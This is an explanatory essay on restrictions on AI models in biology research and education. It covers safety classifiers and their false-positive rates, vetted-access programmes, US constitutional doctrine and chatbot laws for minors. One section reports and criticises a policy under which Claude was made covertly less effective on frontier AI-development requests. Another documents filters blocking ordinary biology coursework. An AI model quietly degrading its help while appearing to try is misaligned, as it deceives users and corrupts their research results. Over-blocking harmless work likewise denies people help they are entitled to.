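AI companies already restrict the use of their models for biology, filtering requests from the general public and giving approved users fuller access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model that the company sells in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use, and its safeguards block or limit some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI filters its ordinary models and reserves a separate one, GPT-Rosalind, for approved life scientists.

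### What the filters block

A biology filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for restricted material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company built the one for Fable 5. Anthropic wrote rules separating permitted from restricted biology, used them to produce training examples, and trained the classifier on those examples. When the classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user still got an answer, but a weaker one.

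Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It deliberately blocks the first two, along with part of the third as a safety margin. The company and a scientist may therefore disagree about which requests were wrongly blocked. For Anthropic, these are harmless requests caught in the margin, such as a student's question about cell division. A virologist would also include her vaccine project, even though the filter is designed to block it.

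A scientist's work can look much like an attacker's. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured the effect on ordinary coursework using 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 (36%), while the older Opus 4.8 answered them all.

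| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics, computer security | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall figure of 36% depends on the mix of subjects. The filter blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%, in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine combined. The sample is small, and it consists of the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random selection. The test also ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block produced an error message instead of an answer from the weaker model.

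In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products in its own testing. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The figure includes justified fallbacks, so it does not show what share of harmless requests the filter still blocked. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

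Neither figure is for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards therefore reduce performance very little on average across a broad range of science, but that doesn't help a researcher whose whole project is about viruses.

Complaints from scientists show how a block can affect research, but not how often blocks happen. A researcher answering a Nigerian government call for Lassa fever vaccines wanted help comparing the virus's local strains and choosing parts of it for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude withheld some of that help, and the Chinese model DeepSeek provided it. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber wrote that Codex, the company's coding agent, stopped during an overnight research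 task. The subscriber feared that such limits would further disadvantage scientists in Brazil, who already have less access to computing and laboratory supplies. A virologist in Taiwan reported being blocked after asking whether infected cells change in acidity.

### A base-rate example

A filter can make few mistakes and still block mostly honest people, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose that a company receives a million biology requests, of which 100 come from people planning harm. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow:

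harmful requests blocked = 0.95 × 100 = 95

harmless requests blocked = 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 19,998

harmless share of all blocks = 19,998 ÷ (19,998 + 95) ≈ 99.5%

Cutting the 2% error rate by 85%, to 0.3%, would still leave about 3,000 wrongful blocks, or 97% of all blocks. For at least half of the blocks to stop dangerous requests, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

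Frequent users would notice the errors most. A scientist who sent 50 requests in a day would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block at the original 2% rate, if errors were independent. Real errors cluster by subject, so a virologist might be wrongly blocked several times a day and a botanist not at all.

The filter could still be justified despite these numbers. It wrongly blocks about 210 requests for each harmful one it stops. If each wrongful block wastes five minutes, users lose about 17 hours per harmful request stopped, which is worth it to prevent even a slight chance of a deadly epidemic. The loss is much greater if some of the blocks end vaccine projects. The benefit also depends on whether the attacker could have done more with the model's answer than without it.

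### Whether chatbots help attackers

Early tests found little sign that language models could help people plan biological attacks better than the internet alone. In one study described by Peppin and colleagues, Soice and colleagues had small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots to plan an attack. They concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. The RAND Corporation included that comparison in a study of 45 participants, randomly giving some teams a language model as well as the internet. Those teams' plans did not score significantly higher than the plans of teams with only the internet. OpenAI found no significant benefit from GPT-4 among 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, while Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without fully describing its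 methods.

A small trial can miss a real effect, and later trials with newer models produced conflicting results. In 2025, Anthropic had people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. That summer, the non-profit Active Site tested laboratory skill by asking 153 novices to attempt harmless tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. A chatbot may therefore improve a written plan more than it improves a beginner's chance of carrying it out.

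Anthropic now bases its case on more capable models. It says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. R&D World reports that the company rated Fable 5.1 as CB-1, meaning that it might help someone with a basic technical background produce a biological or chemical weapon. The higher CB-2 category covers models that can substitute for human experts in creating novel threats.

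Anthropic also cites an American intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive weapons programmes. That is a weaker reason for filtering a public chatbot, because a government can hire trained scientists and run an open-weight model. The filter is more likely to hinder amateurs or small groups. The Lassa researcher's experience suggests that they too could switch to another model, but they would still lose some help if that model were less capable at laboratory work. This reasoning supports blocking practical help with dangerous pathogens on the most capable models, but it supports blocking questions about giraffes only as a temporary measure while the company improves its classifier.

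### Who qualifies for vetted access

Vetted access should reduce wrongful blocks because it takes legitimate scientists out of the general filter. Both companies vet mainly through institutions.

| Programme | What it offers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | Life science researchers; Mythos goes to vetted organisations |
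| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's ordinary models for biology research | Organisations, through an authorised representative |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's specialised life sciences model | Eligible business customers, and academic laboratories at US universities |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through an API | Researchers, public health teams and others with defensive projects |

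OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the company's requirements for ordinary models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for their organisation. The research must fit the institution's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. The terms also call for controls against misuse by insiders and a named person to oversee those controls. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If misuse of the access leads to a third party's claim, the institution must also cover OpenAI's costs, with an exception for some government bodies.

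These conditions suit a drug company or a large university, which already has lawyers and security staff. The approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education", so a class could work through its university's access, but a student could not apply alone. A researcher with no organisation could not meet the affiliation requirement.

GPT-Rosalind has narrower entry rules. In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI offers American university laboratories a separate plan, and a university's ChatGPT Edu subscription does not count. Meeting the criteria may not be enough for organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Request access*, because the company describes the research preview as a limited release.

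Anthropic's programme was at first open only to selected US organisations by invitation, but life scientists can now apply. On its Mythos 5.2 page, the company does not list the required documents or explain whether students, independent researchers or foreign institutions qualify. Its ordinary discounted plan for scientists gives some idea of how it verifies academics. A principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution must register, and can then add the laboratory's other researchers. In August, biologists on that plan were still limited to Opus models while the company worked on wider access.

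Approved biologists may not need the strongest model. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6%. For this kind of work, access to Opus, the cheaper model, with looser filters could be nearly as useful as access to Mythos. Anthropic also normally requires Mythos customers to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may worry scientists with unpublished results.

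Scientists in poorer countries face practical obstacles even when the rules allow them access. OpenAI's trusted access for its ordinary models is not limited to American organisations. The model is free to use under OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which Bind, a software vendor, describes as open to academic and non-profit groups worldwide. But the programme supports only defensive and public health projects, so a geneticist studying a crop disease may not qualify. The Taiwanese virologist pays for a personal account because the university cannot afford an institutional one. The lack of an institutional account need not rule the university out, because OpenAI's form lets an organisation apply without an existing account number, but someone there would have to accept the security duties and the liability.

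An immunology doctoral student in the United States suggested on the same forum that OpenAI verify individuals once a year, using background checks, transcripts, grants and publications. This would help people whose universities won't apply, but OpenAI could no longer rely on the university's supervision, which is part of what makes an approved user safer. Confirmation from a supervisor or a national science academy could replace some of that supervision.

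OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. But its trusted access terms let it suspend a user whenever it considers this necessary, without a refund, and don't promise a deadline for decisions or an independent appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted both for access to restricted viral data. The companies could adopt them without weakening their filters.

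### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic also restricted the help Claude gives AI researchers. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced a passage from it saying that the company had made Claude less effective, without telling the user, on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were building the software that prepares and runs large training jobs and designing AI chips.

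Anthropic said it set the limit because recent models could speed up their own development and because its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. Enforcing that ban by technical means would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it. The first reason is a recognisable safety argument, since supporters of slower AI development want to limit this kind of acceleration. Enforcing the ban also protects Anthropic's business.

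Researchers objected within days. The Decoder reported that Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the covert approach "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of the open-source start-up Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported accusations of "secret sabotage".

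The company soon reversed itself and promised to make the safeguards visible, but it kept the limit. It told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance ..." (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop this category of refusals altogether.

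Brown's complaint would apply even to an open refusal, because it concerned who gets to do AI research. Secrecy caused a different harm. If the computer scientist with the cheaper training method asks Claude to write the code for her experiment and it refuses, she can write the code herself or use another model. If it quietly gives her poor code, the experiment may fail, and she may wrongly conclude that her method doesn't work. She could then publish that result with no reason to suspect the tool. An independent evaluator could similarly report the weakened answers as the model's real ability.

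Hidden limits also prevent anyone from counting a filter's mistakes. The unsigned biology test was possible because Fable 5 returned a visible error message whenever it blocked a question. Users can't report a mistaken block they can't see, and even those the limit never affected have reason to doubt their results. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its system card, but a researcher can't determine which of her answers to distrust from a general warning in a 319-page document.

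The best argument for keeping blocks secret is that a visible block helps a determined user learn where the limit lies. That might matter for a weapon, but it is a poor reason to corrupt a scientist's work, and Anthropic's own biology filter operated without secrecy.

### When government pressure makes a private limit public

The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so these refusals ordinarily do not violate it, however important the company is to research. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind a private non-profit running public-access television channels in New York, even though the city had chosen it to run them and the state regulated it heavily. A scientist who loses access may have a contract claim, but the companies write their contracts to keep wide discretion.

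The government becomes responsible for the company's decision if it coerces the company, or encourages it so strongly that the law treats the decision as the government's own. The Supreme Court stated that test in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), where it held that paying for patients' care and regulating nursing homes did not make the state responsible for the homes' decisions about those patients.

*Carlin Communications v. Mountain States* (1987) shows that a company's restriction can begin as state action and later become a private choice. An Arizona prosecutor threatened to charge a telephone company if it kept carrying a business's sexually explicit recorded messages, and the company cut the business off. The Ninth Circuit attributed that decision to the state but held that the company could later exclude such messages under its own policy. By the same reasoning, if officials threatened Anthropic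 with export controls unless it blocked virology, the blocks would be attributed to the government. If the threat ended and Anthropic kept the filter because it thought doing so was wise, a scientist would no longer have a constitutional claim.

Proving that government pressure caused a company to restrict speech is often difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people blamed pressure from federal officials after social media companies restricted their posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court found that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials, partly because the companies had their own reasons for moderating and had begun before much of the pressure. A biologist who blamed the government for Fable 5's filter would have the same problem, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology blocked, before the Commerce Department's order of 12 June,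 and has consistently given its own safety reasons.

A company's decision can also count as government action when officials cooperate with the company without threatening it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test some workers for drugs. The Supreme Court still applied the constitutional limits on government searches, because the rules had removed legal obstacles to the testing and given the government a right to the results. R&D World reports that Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. That partnership alone would not make a rejection a government action. A rejected scientist would have a better case if officials had written the criteria, received the applications or vetoed particular applicants.

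The June suspension was clearly government control over access. MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a "set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure". Fable 5 remained suspended. For those few days, a university biologist without access could blame the government directly, but she would still have had to show that using the model was protected expression or a way of receiving it.

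A statute requiring chatbots to refuse weapon instructions would also make refusals government action, at least for the answers it covered. If a company blocked ordinary virology as well, as a precaution, the government would argue that the company had chosen to exceed the law's requirements. A scientist could cite *Smith v. California*, the bookseller case, and argue that fear of liability had caused the extra blocks. Her argument would be strongest if the statute were vague and the company had tightened its filter when the law took effect.

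Public universities are part of the government too, and under OpenAI's terms a professor needs her institution to apply for access. The university may generally decide which software to buy and which projects to support. But if it refused to sponsor her because officials disliked her published opinions, she could sue.

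## Limits on AI in education and for minors

A 15-year-old who wants AI help with algebra could face rules from several sources. Congress could forbid AI companies to serve anyone her age, her state could tell schools how to use AI, and her teacher could ban it from a take-home test.

The free speech objection is strongest against the federal rule, because the government would limit what a private company may offer a minor at home. Courts give a state much more freedom when it tells its own schools what to buy or teach, because it is running its own institutions. A teacher's ban on AI during a test is ordinarily just a decision about how to assess students.

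### The main laws and bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", such as by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The law does not require operators to check users' ages, so an operator that does not ask has fewer duties.

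A stricter California law, SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, closes that gap. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections designed for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law also sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI supported it. Business groups had opposed an early draft unless legislators amended it, although CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction".

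The federal GUARD Act would go furthest. The version that Congress published in May 2026 defines a chatbot as any service that accepts open-ended input and gives responses that are not fully predetermined, unless it is limited to a narrow purpose. An "AI companion" is a chatbot that simulates a sustained personal relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or handles the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

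The bill would require companies to freeze every existing companion account until the user proved they were an adult. A government identity document or a verified bank or app-store account would count as proof, but a typed birth date would not. Minors could not use companions at all, even with a parent's permission. Each violation could cost a company $250,000. All public chatbots, not just companions, would have to tell users that they are not human and do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

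| Measure | Status | Age check | Main effect on minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | None | Same reminders and suicide protocol as adults |
| California's SB 243 | In force | None | Extra reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Determine age, or treat everyone as a minor | Time limits and alerts to parents |
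| Federal GUARD Act | Cleared a Senate committee in April 2026 | Proof of adulthood for companions | No access to companions |

The GUARD Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. One competing bill, from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would let minors use companion chatbots with parental safeguards but forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House passed its own online safety package in June, and a Senate committee then approved four proposals that conflict with it, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

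### A homework tutor under two definitions

Neither SB 243 nor the GUARD Act explicitly exempts educational tools. Suppose a company sells an AI tutor that answers questions in any school subject, remembers that a student struggled with fractions last week, and says something kind when she writes that she is scared of a test.

Under SB 243, Milo clearly gives adaptive, human-like responses, and its memory helps it sustain a relationship. It is less clear whether Milo can meet a student's social needs. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its maker sells it for, so a lonely student who talks to Milo every evening would be good evidence that it can. The company might argue that Milo falls under the exclusion for "productivity and analysis related to source information". But Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*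 stresses that the exclusion covers bots used "only" for the listed purposes, and Milo also comforts people, so it is probably a companion chatbot. The consequences under SB 243 are mild, since the student could keep using Milo and would see some reminders.

Under the GUARD Act, Milo is a chatbot because it can discuss many subjects, while a tutor that could only do algebra might not be. To be a companion, Milo must also simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. Memory alone is not enough. But if Milo responds warmly to the student's fear and asks about it the next day, a prosecutor could argue that it simulates an emotional interaction involving her disclosures. Giving Milo a cartoon face and a life story would also make it look like a fictional character. Nobody under 18 may use a companion, so Milo would lose nearly all its customers if it were one.

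The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's definition, unlike California's, refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. A tutoring chatbot that remembered homework but never asked about feelings would have a good chance of falling outside New York's definition.

Milo's maker could avoid the federal ban by removing the persona and training the tutor to ignore distress, but those changes might not make it safer for a frightened child. The maker might also sell Milo only to schools, since the bill covers companies that make a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". Only students whose schools bought Milo would then have access to it.

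When Governor Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2025, he similarly warned that it might amount to a total ban on minors' use of these products. An exception for tutors would help, but it would need careful drafting. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies already press states to exempt some of their main products, and a company could easily relabel a companion as a study aid. A sensible exception would depend on what the product does. It could cover, for example, tutors that redirect personal conversations and do not encourage attachment.

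### What minors have a right to hear

Minors have their own First Amendment rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case on violent video games, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California argued that its law helped parents, but Scalia replied that it enforced what the state thought parents ought to want, and that many parents did not mind the games. The state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and slightly more aggressive feelings, and one of its experts had found similar effects from cartoons.

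If a chatbot's answers are speech, or something users have a right to receive, *Brown* is a serious obstacle to the GUARD Act. A 16-year-old might use a companion to practise a difficult conversation, write interactive fiction, or ask about her religion. The Act would stop all of this because some companions are dangerous. EFF adds that a parent on military deployment might set up an AI storyteller for a younger child. EFF's Joe Mullin makes a related complaint about a different federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026).

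The justices in *Brown* were less united than the 7–2 vote suggests. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only that the law was too vague, and he warned against assuming that new interactive technology is just like a book. The best argument for treating AI companions differently from books is that a companion can tell a particular child to hide her plans from her parents. But that argument more easily justifies limiting what companions may do to children than barring children from using them.

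The evidence behind the new laws consists mainly of individual tragedies. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after what the Office of Senator Steve Padilla calls coaching by ChatGPT. McQue reports on a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Nobody can use such cases to estimate how often chatbots harm or help people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* acknowledges that many of the studies that find companion chatbots addictive also call for further research.

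The evidence is still stronger in one respect than California's was in *Brown*. A court can read a chatbot's transcripts to see what it told a child, whereas no one could trace an assault to a particular video game. Those transcripts support the parts of these laws that deal with suicide and sexual content. The GUARD Act would make it an offence to release a chatbot with reckless disregard for the fact that it encourages minors to harm themselves. That offence is much easier to defend than the ban on access, and it does not require anyone to show identification.

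### Age checks and anonymous adults

A company cannot exclude minors without also checking the ages of adults. EFF objects that millions of Americans lack a current identity document or an account at a major bank, and that others will give up a chatbot rather than hand over such information. The GUARD Act requires companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it, and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules reduce the danger of a leak, but users must still trust companies to follow them.

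*Lamont* (1965) supports the objection. The Supreme Court thought people would hesitate to ask the Post Office for communist propaganda if officials could see their names. An adult who wants to ask an AI companion about an illness, an affair or his immigration status could hesitate for the same reason.

The main reply is Thayer's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argues that the right to anonymity protects people from retaliation or ostracism by other people, and that a robot cannot ostracise anyone. This argument overlooks the company that stores the conversation and the officials who might demand the record. It also omits *Lamont*, in which the addressee only wanted to read.

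Thayer relies most on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision that upheld age checks on pornographic websites. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and may use "ordinary and appropriate means" to do so, such as requiring proof of age. He compared this to the age checks for alcohol, tobacco and handgun licences. Thayer reads the decision to mean that a government may restrict an online service whenever it could restrict a similar one offline. On that reading, a state's power to protect children from deceptive business practices might support age checks for chatbots.

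That reading is too broad. The Texas law applied to sites on which more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors, so most of what an age check kept from a teenager was speech she had no right to see. Most of what a chatbot tells her is lawful. A power to punish deception would justify action against a chatbot that pretends to be a licensed therapist, but not an age check before every conversation. Thayer partly concedes the difficulty when he advises legislators to avoid content-based rules and to start by identifying the traditional power they are using.

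He also quotes Thomas as saying that the founders did not think free speech included a right to speak to children without going through their parents. Thomas made that argument in a solo dissent in *Brown*, and the Court declined to adopt it. Parental authority may still be a good reason for controls that parents can choose to use, but it is a poor reason for the GUARD Act's ban, which would overrule parents who want their children to have access.

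Thayer's better argument is that a rule covering all chatbots, whatever they discuss, would be content-neutral. It would then face only intermediate scrutiny, and protecting children would easily count as an important interest. He notes that age checks have become easier since the Court rejected an internet indecency law in 1997. But the GUARD Act singles out emotional conversation and fictional personas, which a challenger would call a distinction based on content.

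SB 1119 does not require age checks, because an operator may instead treat every user as a minor. But adults would then face restrictions meant for children. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept books unsuitable for children from adults too, which Justice Frankfurter compared to burning down a house to roast a pig. A suicide hotline notice would hardly trouble an adult, but a time limit would trouble a novelist talking with her chatbot. Operators may well prefer checking ages to annoying their adult customers.

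*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, criticises legislators for copying age checks and bans from social media laws, which it considers ineffective. It recommends parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards instead. The criticism of the bans is fair, but parental controls do little for a child whose parents do not know she uses a companion chatbot.

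### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on a law that limits minors' use of chatbots. The *Garcia* order left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, but it came in a mother's suit for damages. The nearest precedents are about social media, and they conflict.

In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16, finding that NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, was likely to win on free speech grounds (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). This is the closest parallel to the time limits in SB 1119. In June another judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but let the state require a dashboard for parents to monitor a child's account (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*).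 By that reasoning, laws that require tools for parents are more likely to survive a legal challenge than laws that limit children's use.

The Sixth Circuit, however, sided with Ohio that month on a law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, Masnick and Gellis treat the ruling as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography, as they had predicted. In August a California judge refused to block limits on personalised feeds for minors. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), he reasoned that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not the company's speech.

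A state could argue that a companion chatbot resembles a social media feed because both adapt to each user. The comparison is only partly right, because a feed arranges other people's posts while a chatbot composes new sentences. Chatbots also do not connect teenagers with one another, so limiting them restricts less conversation between people than limiting social media does. Courts that uphold social media laws would therefore probably uphold similar chatbot laws, but a ruling against a social media law would not necessarily invalidate a chatbot law.

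### Rules for schools and classrooms

Many state rules on AI in schools require a policy without dictating its content. Ohio ordered every public school district to adopt one by July 2026. Other laws protect human teaching. Illinois bars its community colleges from offering a course taught only by AI. California's September package lets families opt out of school laptops, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). Opting out could also remove some AI tools from a child's school day.

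A student has little basis for a free speech claim against rules like these. Public schools routinely choose textbooks and software, and nobody has a constitutional right to a particular one. The student can still use Milo at home. Her claim would be stronger if the state punished her for doing so, or if officials removed a program because they disliked its political answers.

Private schools have a separate protection. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Lutheran school teacher who had broken state law by teaching a ten-year-old to read in German. The Court based its decision on the liberty of teachers and parents. A state that banned private schools from teaching with AI would have to explain why this was more dangerous than teaching a foreign language.

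Students who challenge a classroom policy usually complain of unfairness rather than censorship. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued after he received detention and a low grade for using AI in a history project. They pointed out that the school handbook did not mention AI. A federal magistrate judge refused to order a better grade because the school could reasonably treat the student's conduct as cheating. The student had copied AI text that cited nonexistent books. The case shows how much discretion judges give teachers, though a punishment based on an unreliable AI detector would be harder to defend.

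### The European rules on emotion and grading

The EU AI Act regulates schools and universities directly. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a school may not use cameras to score how bored its pupils are. The ban does not cover software that tracks a student's gaze during an online exam to check whether she is reading notes, provided the software infers no emotion. Milo would probably be allowed to detect from typed words that a student was upset, because ordinary text is not biometric data, but a version that listened for anxiety in her voice would be illegal in school. The American bills have nearly the opposite emphasis.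 The GUARD Act targets the emotional conversation itself, regardless of how the chatbot detects the emotion.

The Act also classes four educational uses as high-risk: deciding who is admitted, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight, and institutions that use the systems also have duties. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

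Using AI to evaluate students counts as high-risk under the Act, even when the purpose is to guide their learning. Milo would probably be covered if it tested a student and used the results to choose her next lessons. Whoever gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can also take on the developer's duties. A lecturer who pasted essays into a general-purpose chatbot and asked it for grades could unexpectedly trigger those duties, probably for the university.

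Some academics will see these rules as interference with how they assess students, and Article 13 of the EU Charter does protect academic freedom. But an admission decision or a failing grade can change the life of a student who had no say in the choice of software. The rules allow automated grading with safeguards and don't tell lecturers what to teach, so they are a modest limit for a good reason. The ban on emotion recognition is stricter, but universities can still study the technology under the Act's research exclusion, as long as they don't use it on their own students in class.

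### Teachers who want AI and teachers who refuse it

One professor may want to teach with a chatbot her university has banned, and another may refuse to use one the university requires. Both can appeal to academic freedom, and the university can answer both by citing its own freedom to decide how to teach.

Professors' organisations mostly defend individual choice. The American Association of University Professors holds that faculty may choose materials and methods and assess students in the courses for which they are individually responsible, without an administrator's veto. That principle protects professors who assign a chatbot as well as those who ban it. The protection is weaker when several instructors teach sections of the same course, because they may have to agree on common materials. A company's filter may also limit a biology professor's choice in practice by blocking questions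 she wants her class to ask.

The association's 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* is more concerned with compulsory use of AI. In its survey of about 500 members, 71% said that administrators dominated decisions about AI and sought little meaningful input from faculty. The respondents were volunteers from one organisation, so the figure may not describe professors generally. The report calls for a right to opt out. Hundreds of educators went further that summer, signing an open letter refusing to adopt generative AI in their teaching. At about the same time, Ohio State University announced that every undergraduate, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI.

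Schoolteachers' unions accept AI with conditions. In its 2024 policy statement, the National Education Association insists that students and educators remain at the centre of education and that teachers help decide which tools schools adopt. The American Federation of Teachers took $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to start a training academy for teachers. The union has its own reasons to want teachers to learn about AI, but the money makes it a less independent judge of whether schools should buy those companies' products.

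In *Evans-Marshall v. Board of Education* (2010), an Ohio public schoolteacher lost her job after parents objected to books she had assigned. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not let her choose the curriculum against the school board's wishes. A teacher who insisted on using or avoiding Milo against the board's wishes would lose for the same reason.

Professors at public universities have a better claim, because several appeals courts have exempted their teaching from the *Garcetti* rule on employees' official speech. Two cases about grades suggest how a dispute over AI marking might go. In *Parate v. Isibor* (1989), officials at Tennessee State University made an engineering professor sign a form changing a student's grade. The Sixth Circuit held that this compelled him to speak, but that the university could have changed the grade itself. The Third Circuit was less protective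 in *Brown v. Armenti* (2001), holding that a grade is the university's speech, not the professor's.

Under *Parate*, a university could use an AI program to grade essays and record the grades even if the professor objected, but it could not make her sign the program's comments as her own. This division is sensible because students ought to know who judged their work.

A professor who only wants to avoid a mandatory chatbot has a harder case, since universities already require staff to use particular email and course software. Her case is stronger if she shows that the tool changes what or how she teaches, as it would in a writing course that depends on students drafting without help. A university that bans a chatbot is in a stronger position if it gives a reason unrelated to teaching, such as the privacy of student records.

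The outcome of many of these disputes will depend on union agreements and faculty handbooks. A clause that lets instructors decline AI tools without penalty would settle most of the disputes, at private universities as well as public ones. It would give the least protection to adjuncts hired one term at a time, because their departments can choose not to offer them another course.
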